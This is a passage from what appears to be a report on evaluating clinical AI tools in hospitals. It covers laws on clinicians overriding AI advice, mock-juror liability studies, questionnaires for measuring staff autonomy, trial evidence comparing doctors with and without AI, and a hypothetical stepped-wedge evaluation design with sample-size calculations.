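| No punishment for a permitted override | Discipline after mistaken overrides and after mistaken acceptances |
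| No sharing of override data that identifies staff | Smallest group in any published result |

The bill doesn't define "timely", so the hospital has to set a limit for each tool. The restriction on data also needs care, because evaluators must link each override to a patient's record to judge whether it was correct, while managers need only the totals. On a ward with three night nurses, even a total could identify someone. The bill makes exceptions for malpractice cases and other legal actions, so it wouldn't guarantee staff that their overrides stay private.

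California has a narrower law, AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (California Hospital Association, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*, 2026). According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), health facilities must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when decision support informs a patient's care. Facilities also can't have AI alone perform a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. Professional licensing boards can seek an injunction to enforce the law, according to a summary by the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*AB 1979*).

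The phrase "reasonable steps" does not limit the approvals or delays involved in an override. A hospital with only a written policy could argue that it had complied, but one that had tested whether nurses can stop a wrong alert would have much better evidence for that claim.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more specific about design. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Article 14 is useful for checking the on-screen controls, but it doesn't protect staff who use them from an angry manager.

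### The dispute over AB 2575

California's AB 2575 would have added that protection by barring employers from retaliating against staff "based solely" on overriding or relying on clinical decision support. Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), workers still had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, except any that required them to accept the AI's output. The Assembly approved the final version by 51 votes to 16, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979.

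Under the bill, if a patient sued a company or hospital over a faulty AI tool, the defendant could not have argued that a clinician's failure to override the tool was a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves the defendant of liability. The defendant could still have presented evidence that other people shared the blame.

The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored the bill. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, said health workers face a "double bind" because they take the blame if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. Carmen Comsti of the nurses' association added that nurses have a professional duty to speak up for patients and often can't check how a tool reached its answer. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the association's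 president, Sandy Reding, called nurses "the last line of defense" and said employers knew it. It is hard to justify punishing nurses for trying to catch the AI's errors if a hospital's safety case relies on them to do so.

The opponents included the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians. *AB 2575* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the April version, quotes their coalition's warning that the bill would cover long-established tools such as medication safety alerts, take clinicians' time away from patients and weaken oversight of clinical quality. The coalition expected the greatest harm in communities with the fewest resources. Technology groups objected that a ban on tools that "replace or limit" professional judgment could apply to software that already screens scans for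 cancer.

Legislators answered several of these objections by dropping that ban and the long list of facts about each tool that hospitals would have had to disclose. David Simon of the California Hospital Association raised a stronger objection, that a clinician who harmed a patient by overriding good advice might escape any consequences. The final text allowed discipline for substandard care, so the protection wasn't absolute. But this exception could also have weakened the protection too much, since an employer could punish someone for an override and give poor care as the reason.

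According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, Newsom's veto message objected that settling such cases would require the Labor Commissioner to judge clinical standards, which the office lacked the expertise to do. The bill said the commissioner need not rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But it would be difficult to decide whether an employer had punished a worker for the override or for the quality of the care without forming some view of the care. Bihorac notes that the message didn't mention the liability provision, so it's unclear whether Newsom objected to that too.

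Hospitals can handle this problem without waiting for a new law. Before disciplining anyone over an override, a hospital could have clinicians outside the person's chain of command review the decision using only the information available at the time. The *NAVIGATE-AI Nursing Framework* similarly recommends clear procedures that let nurses override wrong advice and escalate concerns without fear for their jobs.

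### Fear of liability

Staff who trust their employer may still worry about a lawsuit. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, explain that this worry could make physicians hesitate to override the AI if they expect blame for ignoring it. Physicians who expect blame for any harm, whatever the AI advised, may instead ignore it altogether and lose the benefit of good advice. The ten physicians they interviewed saw their own judgment as their best protection, but worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI in a busy hospital.

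Experiments with mock jurors suggest that physicians have some reason to fear disagreeing with AI. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 participants considered the case of a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case didn't mention AI, 56% sided with the patient, compared with nearly three-quarters when the AI had found the bleed. If the AI had missed it too, half sided with the patient, but only a third did when they were also told how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan.

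Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested a treatment decision instead. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed by either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and rated how reasonable the physician's decision was from 1 to 7. The physician had either followed the AI's advice or rejected it and given the other dose. These are the average ratings from 1,202 US adults:

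| Dose the physician gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that rejecting standard advice looked worse than accepting it, while accepting or rejecting non-standard advice made little difference. But a physician who rejects standard advice also gives non-standard treatment, so that comparison combines the effects of both. Each row of the table compares physicians who gave the same treatment, and in both rows going against the AI lowered the physician's score by 0.42 points. Among 248 German physicians, who stood in for the medical experts that German courts appoint, the penalty was clear only for the non-standard dose.

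A hospital can reduce this risk by having clinicians make their own assessment before they see the AI's result. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. This order also lets the hospital measure how well clinicians perform unaided.

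In these experiments, people judged cases in which harm had already occurred. The results don't show whether clinicians change their behaviour for fear of that judgment, and none of the experiments had a nurse as the defendant. Grayson Baird, who co-authored the Penn State and Brown experiments, argues that the consequences of disagreeing with AI give radiologists an incentive not to, which leads to unnecessary follow-up tests.

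The nearest evidence on clinicians' behaviour comes from *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026). Liu and Wu randomly assigned 96 physicians in China to four groups and had each diagnose ten written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, and those given no such statement got 59.2%. Physicians who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6%, though that drop could be due to chance. Physicians who were reminded about responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's did best, at 71.7%.

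The experiment had only 24 physicians in each group and no possibility of a real lawsuit, so it can't settle how liability affects care. But it suggests that telling clinicians they are responsible for everything won't by itself make them better at catching errors. A prompt to recheck the evidence when they disagree with the AI may help more, although Liu and Wu warn that people could tire of the prompts.

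A staff survey should ask about discipline and lawsuits separately. If nurses mainly fear discipline, the hospital can change its own policy and publish how it has handled past overrides. If physicians mainly fear lawsuits, the hospital can give them the tool's error rates and a quick way to record why they disagreed, so that a later reviewer can see their reasons as well as the fact that the AI turned out to be right.

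## Measuring professional autonomy, and how much it should count

A nurse may be free to dismiss every sepsis alert while other software assigns her patients, sets the order in which she sees them and schedules her shifts. An evaluation that counted only overrides would not measure these limits on her autonomy.

### What autonomy covers besides override

Researchers studying medical AI often use a model by Schulz and Harrison, who divide physicians' autonomy into seven components. Four are clinical: control over which patients to accept, over diagnosis and treatment, over how others evaluate the care, and over other professionals. The other three are choice of specialty and workplace, control over earnings, and control over the nature and volume of tasks. Overriding a recommendation falls under diagnosis and treatment, so an override rate does not measure most of these components.

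*Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Düvel and colleagues, 2025) used the model to sort the findings of seven interview, workshop and survey studies. None of the studies covered all seven components. Only one, with 12 Italian radiologists, made autonomy its main subject, and only that study set out to recruit doctors who had used medical AI. The others showed people descriptions or videos of possible tools.

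For a hospital, four kinds of control matter most besides override. The first is clinicians' choice of methods, such as reaching a diagnosis before they look at the AI's. The second is control over the order of their tasks. The third is the choice of whether to use the tool at all, which some doctors in the review thought would remove the threat to their autonomy. A participant in *Physicians' attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care*, a German focus-group study, said, "It must be voluntary." The fourth is a say in how the hospital sets up the tool, such as how sensitive an alert should be. Only two of the seven studies discussed customising a tool or helping to design it.

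A tool can increase one kind of control and reduce another. Doctors in all seven studies expected AI to take over routine work and leave them more time for tasks they preferred. Some also feared that hospitals would use AI to search their old records for mistakes, which would reduce their control over how others evaluate their care. An evaluator who asks only whether staff feel autonomous will get an answer that averages these effects.

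### Questionnaires

The Job Content Questionnaire measures "decision latitude" with nine statements. Three concern authority: making many decisions alone, having freedom over how to do the job, and having a say in what happens at work. The other six concern skill, such as learning new things, being creative and having varied tasks. People answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the evaluator reverses the answers to negative statements, such as one about repetitive work. *A cross-sectional study to assess job strain of emergency healthcare workers* gives a scoring formula that amounts to:

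decision latitude = 4 × (sum of the three authority answers) + 2 × (sum of the six skill answers)

Scores run from 24 to 96, and a score below 71 counts as low. Someone who answers 3 to every item scores 72, but changing one authority item to 2 lowers the score to 68, below the cut-off. This cut-off therefore has the same weakness as the burnout cut-offs.

The larger problem is that changes in authority and skill can cancel out in the decision latitude score. Suppose new software removes repetitive paperwork but dictates the order of a nurse's day. The nurse's three authority answers each fall by one step, which subtracts 12 points, and the six skill answers each rise by one step, which adds 12. The total stays the same, though the nurse has lost a good deal of control. Evaluators should therefore report the authority items separately, as *Educational and Employment Outcomes among Young Australians*,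 a study unrelated to AI, did. With only three items, that separate score may be unreliable. Among the nurse practitioners in *How Organisational Dynamics Impact Decision Latitude, Social Support, Self‐Identity Through Work*, the authority items had an internal consistency of 0.58, below the usual minimum of 0.7.

The Work Design Questionnaire suits AI better because it has separate three-item scales for autonomy in scheduling, decisions and methods. Staff rate from 1 to 5 whether their job lets them, for example, decide the order in which they do things, use their own judgment, or choose how to go about the work. Each scale's score is the mean of its items. The full questionnaire also covers matters such as physical ergonomics, which *The Job Perception Inventory* gives as a reason for designing a new one for work with AI, but a hospital can use only the nine autonomy items.

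Wu (2026), in *Head Nurse Digital Leadership and Staff Nurse–GenAI Collaboration in Chinese Hospitals*, gave the decisions scale to 336 nurses who worked with generative AI. Support from head nurses was more closely linked to confidence with digital tools among nurses who reported more autonomy. But Wu treated autonomy as a condition that might help nurses work with AI, so the study doesn't show whether AI changed their autonomy.

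The closest thing to a test of that comes from outside health care. Tafvelin, Forsgren and Stenling (2026), in *How is automation related to work characteristics and employee well-being?*, compared 345 Swedish social workers who had automated decision support for benefit claims with 1,083 who didn't. Autonomy in decisions averaged 4.19 with the software and 4.22 without it, a difference that was not significant, but those with the software reported heavier workloads and less contact with clients. The workers were surveyed only once. The survey also left out the scales for autonomy over scheduling and methods, so the software could have rearranged people's days without affecting the autonomy score.

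The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire has a four-item scale for influence at work. *Entering the new normal*, a study of remote working, quotes an item about how much influence people have on decisions about their work. *Occupational resource profiles for an addressee orientation in occupational health management* used related items about influence over what people do and how they do it. Each answer scores 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and the scale score is the mean.

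This scale's advantage is that a hospital can compare its results with published norms. *Validation of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire Version III and Establishment of Benchmarks* (Berthelsen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 50.2 among Swedish employees and 53.8 among professionals, and treats a difference of 5 to 10 points as the smallest that matters. If everyone on a ward lowers one of the four answers by one step, the average falls by 6.25 points, which is just enough to matter. But the average for a ward of 30 nurses has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a hospital should pool several wards before drawing conclusions.

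Nursing has its own scales, including the Dempster Practice Behaviour Scale. *Relationships Between Nurses' Self‐Leadership Practices, Professional Autonomy, Job Satisfaction* used a Finnish version, in which nurses rate 24 items from 1 to 5. The items fall into five groups. Six items concern authority, such as having the right to act, and four concern permission and freedom from constraint. The rest cover qualities such as competence, determination and self-respect. As with decision latitude, a total score could hide a loss of authority if a tool also made nurses feel more competent.

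| Questionnaire | What the items cover | Score | Use in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job Content Questionnaire, decision latitude | Authority and use of skills | 24 to 96 | Apparently none with clinicians; could be used |
| Work Design Questionnaire, autonomy | Scheduling, decisions and methods, on separate scales | 1 to 5 | Decisions scale only, with nurses and social workers |
| Copenhagen questionnaire, influence | Influence over decisions, content and methods of work | 0 to 100 | Apparently none with clinicians; could be used |
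| Dempster scale, Finnish version | Authority, permission, competence and self-respect | 24 to 120 | Apparently none; could be used |

Studies of AI sometimes measure something related to autonomy rather than autonomy itself. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption* used four items about whether AI would threaten people's professional identity. A psychologist could feel that threat and still have full control over their working day. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* has a four-item measure that is a closer match for scheduling software, covering being made to do tasks and being restricted in how to behave. It was designed for employees in general, so a hospital would need to test it with clinicians first.

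None of the four main questionnaires includes a question on whether staff can decline to use a particular tool or had a say in setting it up. A hospital could add one question on each. It should report the answers separately, since a scale score that included them could no longer be compared with the scale's norms. The Work Design Questionnaire's nine autonomy items plus those two would be a reasonable set for most hospitals, because the answers would show which kind of control had changed.

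### Interviews and observation

Interviews can reveal forms of control that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. One clinician said you could enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the model expects a fitter patient to respond to treatment. Mingels and colleagues call this "tinkering", or learning what a tool is good for by experimenting with it.

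Tinkering with a model's inputs, such as a patient's age, is control over methods, and an override log would misrepresent it. If a clinician entered a false age of 70, the log would show a recommendation for a 70-year-old and perhaps an acceptance. Tinkering is also risky, because a model tested on patients' real ages may predict poorly for invented ones. A hospital that discovered the practice might offer a separate screen for trying different inputs, which would preserve the clinician's freedom and keep false ages out of the record.

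The Dutch study is weak evidence about autonomy in general. The original interviews were about what information clinicians want, so the interviewer didn't ask who controls their work. Of the 26 clinicians invited, 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time, so the sample may underrepresent clinicians with little control over their day.

Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, did design their interviews around the seven components. They spoke to seven German hospital doctors who had used an AI tool that recommends antibiotics for sepsis. Most didn't expect to lose clinical autonomy, though some thought savings from AI could lead to pressure over costs. One imagined health insurers pressing doctors to listen to the AI.

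The interviews also showed that questions about autonomy can easily draw answers about other things. Half of the 22 subthemes had only an indirect connection with autonomy or none. For example, doctors talked about whether AI would change their income, which is different from whether they would control that income. Questions about particular events would probably work better. An interviewer could ask when the software last changed what someone did next, whether they agreed with the change, and what would have happened if they had ignored it.

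Researchers can check those accounts by observing staff at work. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* combined observation of care teams with sessions in which clinicians thought aloud while using AI interfaces. To study autonomy, an observer could follow nurses for a shift and note what prompted each change of task: the nurse's own plan, a patient, a colleague or software. If software prompted 5 of 50 changes before an AI tool's launch and 20 of 50 afterwards, the observer should ask which of the 20 the nurses would have made anyway, because a timely reminder takes away less control than an order to leave one patient for another.

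### The case against counting autonomy

Measuring autonomy is worthwhile only if clinicians' control over their work matters. One argument against counting it has three premises: AI is sometimes more accurate than clinicians, overriding it in those cases makes care less accurate, and patients' interests come before clinicians' interest in controlling their work. If all three hold, a hospital should not mark a tool down for reducing autonomy, and might prefer one that clinicians can't override.

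The evidence for the first premise is good, at least on written cases. In the 2024 GPT-4 trial, access to the model barely changed physicians' scores, though the model alone did far better. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that the model didn't save the physicians a significant amount of time either (519 seconds per case compared with 565).

Tanner reports that in a Harvard-led study a later model, OpenAI's o1-preview, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at handling emergency triage scenarios, recommending tests and managing cases. That supports the claim that AI can be more accurate than doctors, but comparing a model with doctors can't show what happens when doctors have the model's advice and the final say.

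Newer trials do test that. They include randomised trials of open-ended diagnosis, although Sánchez describes the GPT-4 trial as the only one. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France, diagnosed difficult written cases. One group gave its diagnoses, saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could then revise. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Bentegeac and colleagues also quote results from Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of two ways for clinicians and AI to work together.

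| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials scored answers differently, so the results are mainly comparable within a row. In every row, the AI alone did better than clinicians using it.

In the kidney trial, there were 178 answers where the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and doctors switched to a correct diagnosis in only 85 of them. In the other 93, their freedom to reject the advice led to a wrong answer, which directly supports the second premise. Radiologists have shown the same reluctance. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a study in which AI outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays, on one measure.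 Using the AI did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they put too little weight on its output.

*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone. But *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies that found this happened less often than expected. The kidney trial suggests that the combination could outperform both. In the AI group, roughly nine in ten answers were either right from the start or followed by a correct AI suggestion, so doctors who knew exactly when to switch could have scored about 90%. Removing the doctors' final say would have lost the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

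The second premise is therefore true only when clinicians can't tell good advice from bad often enough to make their overrides worthwhile. This was the case in the kidney trial, but not in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, where physicians who saw mostly poor recommendations did better than they would have by following them all. Training may also affect how well clinicians can judge the advice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in which physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.

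The third premise is right about conflicts between patients' safety and clinicians' preferences, but many questions of autonomy involve no such conflict. A diagnostic model's accuracy doesn't justify letting software set a nurse's shifts or making a doctor use a scribe. At most, the argument shows that clinicians' control over diagnosis and treatment can put patients at too much risk.

### Testing the replies

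Defenders of clinicians' final say reply that average accuracy doesn't settle an individual case. A model may be right for 90% of similar patients, but the clinician may have information about this one that the model lacks, as Adam Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter. That is a sound point, but not every feeling that a patient is different deserves the same respect. If most of a group's overrides replace right advice with wrong, the group's judgment about when to make exceptions is doing harm, even if some overrides are good. Chart review can show whether overrides mostly correct errors or introduce them, but written cases can't, because they give the doctor and the model the same facts and leave little room for bedside knowledge.

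One objection is that written cases differ from real wards. Bentegeac and colleagues acknowledge that their cases were tidy and built around a single diagnosis. They also cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, in which models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. This review is the best evidence against applying the 77.1% to a hospital. However, it necessarily includes older and weaker models, and real wards are harder for doctors too, because they are tired and interrupted there.

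More realistic studies don't yet settle the matter. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors questioned simulated patients and diagnosed them correctly in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without. So AI can help doctors in conversations as well as on written cases, at least in simulation. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, which covers 102,059 real online consultations, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. But they had seen the list, so the figure measures agreement and can't show whether the clinicians or the AI were more accurate.

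A hospital can get better evidence from its own silent trial. Expert reviewers could compare the AI's hidden recommendations with what clinicians decided without them, then repeat the comparison after launch with clinicians who see the advice. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. That comparison alone would have made the kidney trial look like a complete success, because it leaves out the extra 20 points that GPT-5 scored on its own. Evaluators need results for physicians without AI, physicians with AI, and the AI alone to measure how much giving physicians the final say improves or worsens decisions.

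A different reply is that accountability requires control, because it's unfair to blame doctors for decisions they can't change. Some of the German doctors made this argument, and the Dutch clinicians reported that they answer for decisions involving AI but have little legal or organisational support when its output is uncertain. Xu and colleagues help make the point precise by distinguishing control (the ability to intervene on a particular output), oversight (the arrangements by which people govern the AI's use) and final authority (formal responsibility for the decision). A doctor can hold final authority over a decision while a system they didn't choose and can't inspect shapes it.

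The reply is a sound objection to taking control away from clinicians while still blaming them for errors. But a hospital could also fix that mismatch by shifting the blame. Some doctors in the 2025 review by Grosser and colleagues suggested that developers or hospitals should share responsibility. People also already accept some automated decisions. Sánchez describes a trial, in 900 people with diabetes, of software that screens for eye disease without a specialist checking each result. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets set in advance. Accountability is therefore a reason to settle who answers for errors before anyone loses the power to correct them, but it doesn't require a clinician to make every decision.

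The last reply is that losing control may harm staff. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, an interview study in intensive care, draws on wider research that links autonomy at work to less stress, lower turnover and better performance. The effect on burnout may be small, however. Among the Swedish social workers, autonomy correlated only weakly with burnout (−0.18 for those with automated support and −0.09 for those without), while workload correlated with it at 0.66 and 0.68. This suggests that a hospital worried about burnout should look at workload first.

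The survey can't rule out a larger effect in health care. Most of the social workers still had plenty of autonomy, so it provides little evidence about people whose software leaves them hardly any. Nobody seems to have measured clinicians' autonomy before and after an AI tool arrived and then followed their health or turnover. The reply is plausible, and a hospital that collects both measures could test it.

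### Goal, means or limit

An evaluator can treat autonomy as a goal in itself, so that a hospital would give up some other benefit to keep it, but it is hard to say how much. This position makes most sense for shifts, breaks and the order of routine tasks, because staff live with the consequences every day and patients often lose nothing if staff decide.

If autonomy is valued only as a means, it is worth protecting only where it leads to something else, such as fewer errors or lower turnover. This is the natural position on diagnosis and treatment, because the hospital can leave the final say with clinicians where they improve on the AI and reconsider that where they don't. But it is biased toward effects that appear early. A gain in accuracy may appear within weeks, while experienced nurses may take two years to leave, so the hospital has to keep measuring long enough to see both.

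Treating autonomy as a limit means that clinicians keep a minimum level of it, however large the average benefit of reducing it further. For example, a hospital might always let a clinician pause an action they believe is about to cause serious harm, however accurate the AI is. Some of those pauses will be mistaken and will delay good care. The rule is still easier to defend than a general right to ignore the AI, because a pause is short and a colleague can review it.

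The positions can lead to different decisions about the same tool. Suppose software that orders nurses' tasks raises the share of deteriorating patients whom staff reach within 15 minutes from 80% to 84%, while nurses' influence at work falls from 54 to 44 on the Copenhagen scale. An evaluator who treats autonomy as a goal has to weigh the faster response against the nurses' loss of influence. One who treats it as a means would keep the software unless turnover or missed errors rose. One who had set a limit of a 5-point fall in influence would reject the current version and ask for a change, perhaps letting nurses reorder the list. If staff still reach 84% of patients in time after that change, the limit has not made care less timely. If the figure drops back to 80%, the hospital must decide whether to keep the limit when it means reaching 4 fewer of every 100 deteriorating patients in time.

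## One evaluation with all the measures, worked through for a large hospital

Most hospitals will have to weigh patient outcomes, burnout, skill, overrides and autonomy together. A hypothetical hospital is introducing an AI tool that recommends when staff should escalate care for a deteriorating inpatient, for example by calling a senior doctor. The hospital has 24 adult wards with about 30 nurses and doctors each, or about 720 staff in total. Staff can accept, change or decline each recommendation.

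The hospital can't assume that the tool will help patients. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier randomised trials. In one, showing staff AI risk scores did not improve patient outcomes, while in the other, a system based on nurses' recorded concerns reduced deaths. Kim and colleagues expect results in 2027 from their own trial in four South Korean hospitals. Its stated objectives cover cardiac arrests, deaths, length of stay and the treatment that follows an alert, but not effects on staff.

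### What the hospital's resources make possible

The hospital is well resourced, which here means that it has four things many hospitals lack. Each has a cheaper substitute.

| Resource | What the hospital does with it | What a smaller hospital could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Audit logs | Times the response to every recommendation | Count responses by hand on a few sample shifts |
| Analysts | Separate the tool's effect from changes over time | Compare ward averages in a spreadsheet |
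| Simulation centre | Runs override drills with monitors and actors | Run a drill in a side room with a paper chart and one colleague acting |
| Staff cover | Frees staff for AI-off sessions | Give staff ten-minute written cases |

A short staff survey and an audit of the override policy need none of these resources. The minimum evaluation in Digital Health Canada's toolkit is a before-and-after comparison of two to four indicators with a brief written summary. A small hospital could use a burnout question and a side-room drill as two of the indicators. It would learn whether something had changed, but it would be harder to tell whether the tool caused the change.

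### Introducing the tool in steps

The hospital runs a stepped-wedge trial, like the Wisconsin scribe study, but assigns starting dates to whole wards instead of individual clinicians. It randomly divides the wards into four groups of six. After an 8-week baseline, group 1 starts using the tool in week 9, group 2 in week 17, group 3 in week 25 and group 4 in week 33. When the trial ends after 40 weeks, group 1 has used the tool for 32 weeks and group 4 for 8 weeks.

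*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a trial like this on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, with five more wards starting every two months. The trial's sepsis alert used fixed rules instead of machine learning. On wards that were still waiting to start, the alert ran silently. The hypothetical hospital does the same, so it can compare how quickly staff treat similar patients with and without a recommendation.

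Burnout can rise and fall within a year for reasons unrelated to the tool, so a before-and-after comparison, though simpler, could be misleading. Maunder, Heeney and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in burnout and psychological distress in hospital staff over 12 months*, surveyed 538 people at a Toronto hospital four times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Emotional exhaustion peaked in winter or spring, depending on the occupational group, and was lower by summer. A hospital that launched a tool between the spring and summer surveys might have credited the tool with the improvement. In week 24 of the stepped-wedge trial, 12 wards have the tool and 12 don't, so the hospital can compare them in the same season.

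In a parallel trial, 12 wards would start in week 9 and the other 12 would wait until the trial was over. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, usually prefer this design where it is feasible, because the two groups provide data over the same dates. In a stepped-wedge trial, most of the data without the tool come from early in the trial and most of the data with it come later, with an average gap of 16 weeks in this hospital. If burnout were rising by 0.05 points every eight weeks for unrelated reasons, a simple comparison of results with and without the tool would show a rise of 0.10 points even if the tool had no effect.

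Analysts can correct for this by estimating the background change in each 8-week period, but they usually have to assume this change is the same on every ward. Winter may be much harder for staff on medical wards than for staff on surgical ones. The hospital therefore puts three medical and three surgical wards in each group, and the analysts check whether the two types of ward follow different trends.

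The hospital has two reasons for accepting the weaker design, both of which Hemming and Taljaard recognise. Its trainers can prepare only six wards at a time, and several ward leaders will take part only if their wards get the tool during the trial. Without those constraints, the hospital should run the parallel trial and, if the tool works, offer it to the waiting wards afterwards.

Staff who work on several wards can take habits learned with the tool to wards that don't have it, which blurs the comparison, so the hospital keeps its temporary nurses within one group of wards where it can. It also leaves the first week after each launch out of the log comparison, because staff are still learning. Kim and colleagues likewise allow seven days for each transition.

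Burnout and skill loss may build up with use, but the traditional method of analysis assumes that the full effect appears at once and then stays constant (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025, *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*). If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can have the wrong sign.

This could happen in the hospital's own trial. Suppose the tool has no effect on burnout after 8 weeks of use, but raises it by 0.1 points after 16 weeks, 0.2 after 24 and 0.3 after 32. The average rise is 0.15. If the analysts allow for each ward's usual level and the calendar period, then estimate a single constant effect, their calculation amounts to

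estimate = 1.0 × (effect at 8 weeks) + 0.3 × (effect at 16) − 0.1 × (effect at 24) − 0.2 × (effect at 32)

The result is −0.05, so the tool would appear to have reduced burnout slightly. The later effects count negatively because the calculation partly compares wards that have just started using the tool with wards that have had it for months. The analysts should estimate a separate effect for each length of use instead. The estimate for 32 weeks will be imprecise because only six wards use the tool for that long.

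### A calendar for the measures

The staff survey covers all 24 wards in the last two weeks of each 8-week period. It has 25 questions on burnout, task load and autonomy, and takes about five minutes. At the end of each period, analysts extract response times, overrides, overtime and missed breaks from the hospital's records. Clinicians also review a sample of accepted, changed and declined recommendations.

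| Weeks | Wards with the tool | AI-off sessions | Override drills, in the last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0 | Weeks 5–6 | Group 1 before launch |
| 9–16 | 6 | None | Group 1 after eight weeks' use, group 2 before launch |
| 17–24 | 12 | Weeks 21–22 | Group 2 after eight weeks' use, group 3 before launch |
| 25–32 | 18 | None | Group 3 after eight weeks' use, group 4 before launch |
| 33–40 | 24 | Weeks 37–38 | Group 4 after eight weeks' use |

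In the AI-off sessions, four people from each ward work through simulated cases of deterioration without the tool. The hospital rotates three sets of cases among them. The second session is the most informative because only half the wards have the tool by then. The tool stays on for real patients throughout.

For each override drill, the hospital randomly picks 15 nurses from the group. Those in the first drill have completed training but haven't yet used the tool with patients. Different nurses do the second drill, eight weeks after launch, so nobody can remember the planted error. Across the four groups, 60 nurses do the drill before launch and 60 afterwards. In weeks 16, 24 and 32, nurses who have used the tool and nurses who are about to start do the drill in the same week. If only the nurses who have used the tool do badly, the season is an unlikely cause.

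If everyone takes part, the five surveys use 300 hours of staff time. The AI-off sessions use 432 hours at an hour and a half each, and the drills use 240 at two hours each. The total is 972 hours, or about half of one nurse's working year. The hospital also has to pay for analysts, actors and chart reviewers.

### How many staff need to answer the survey

The hospital wants to be able to detect a difference of 0.2 points on the burnout scale, which runs from 0 to 4. It expects a standard deviation of 0.8. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the formula for comparing two groups in a single survey. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, it is

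staff per group = 7.85 × 2 × 0.8² ÷ 0.2² = 251

People on the same ward share a manager, a workload and often a mood, so the hospital must correct for similarity, as in the colonoscopy example. With 30 people per ward and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45, which raises the number of staff needed to about 615 per group. That would take 21 wards per group, or 42 in all, but the hospital has only 24.

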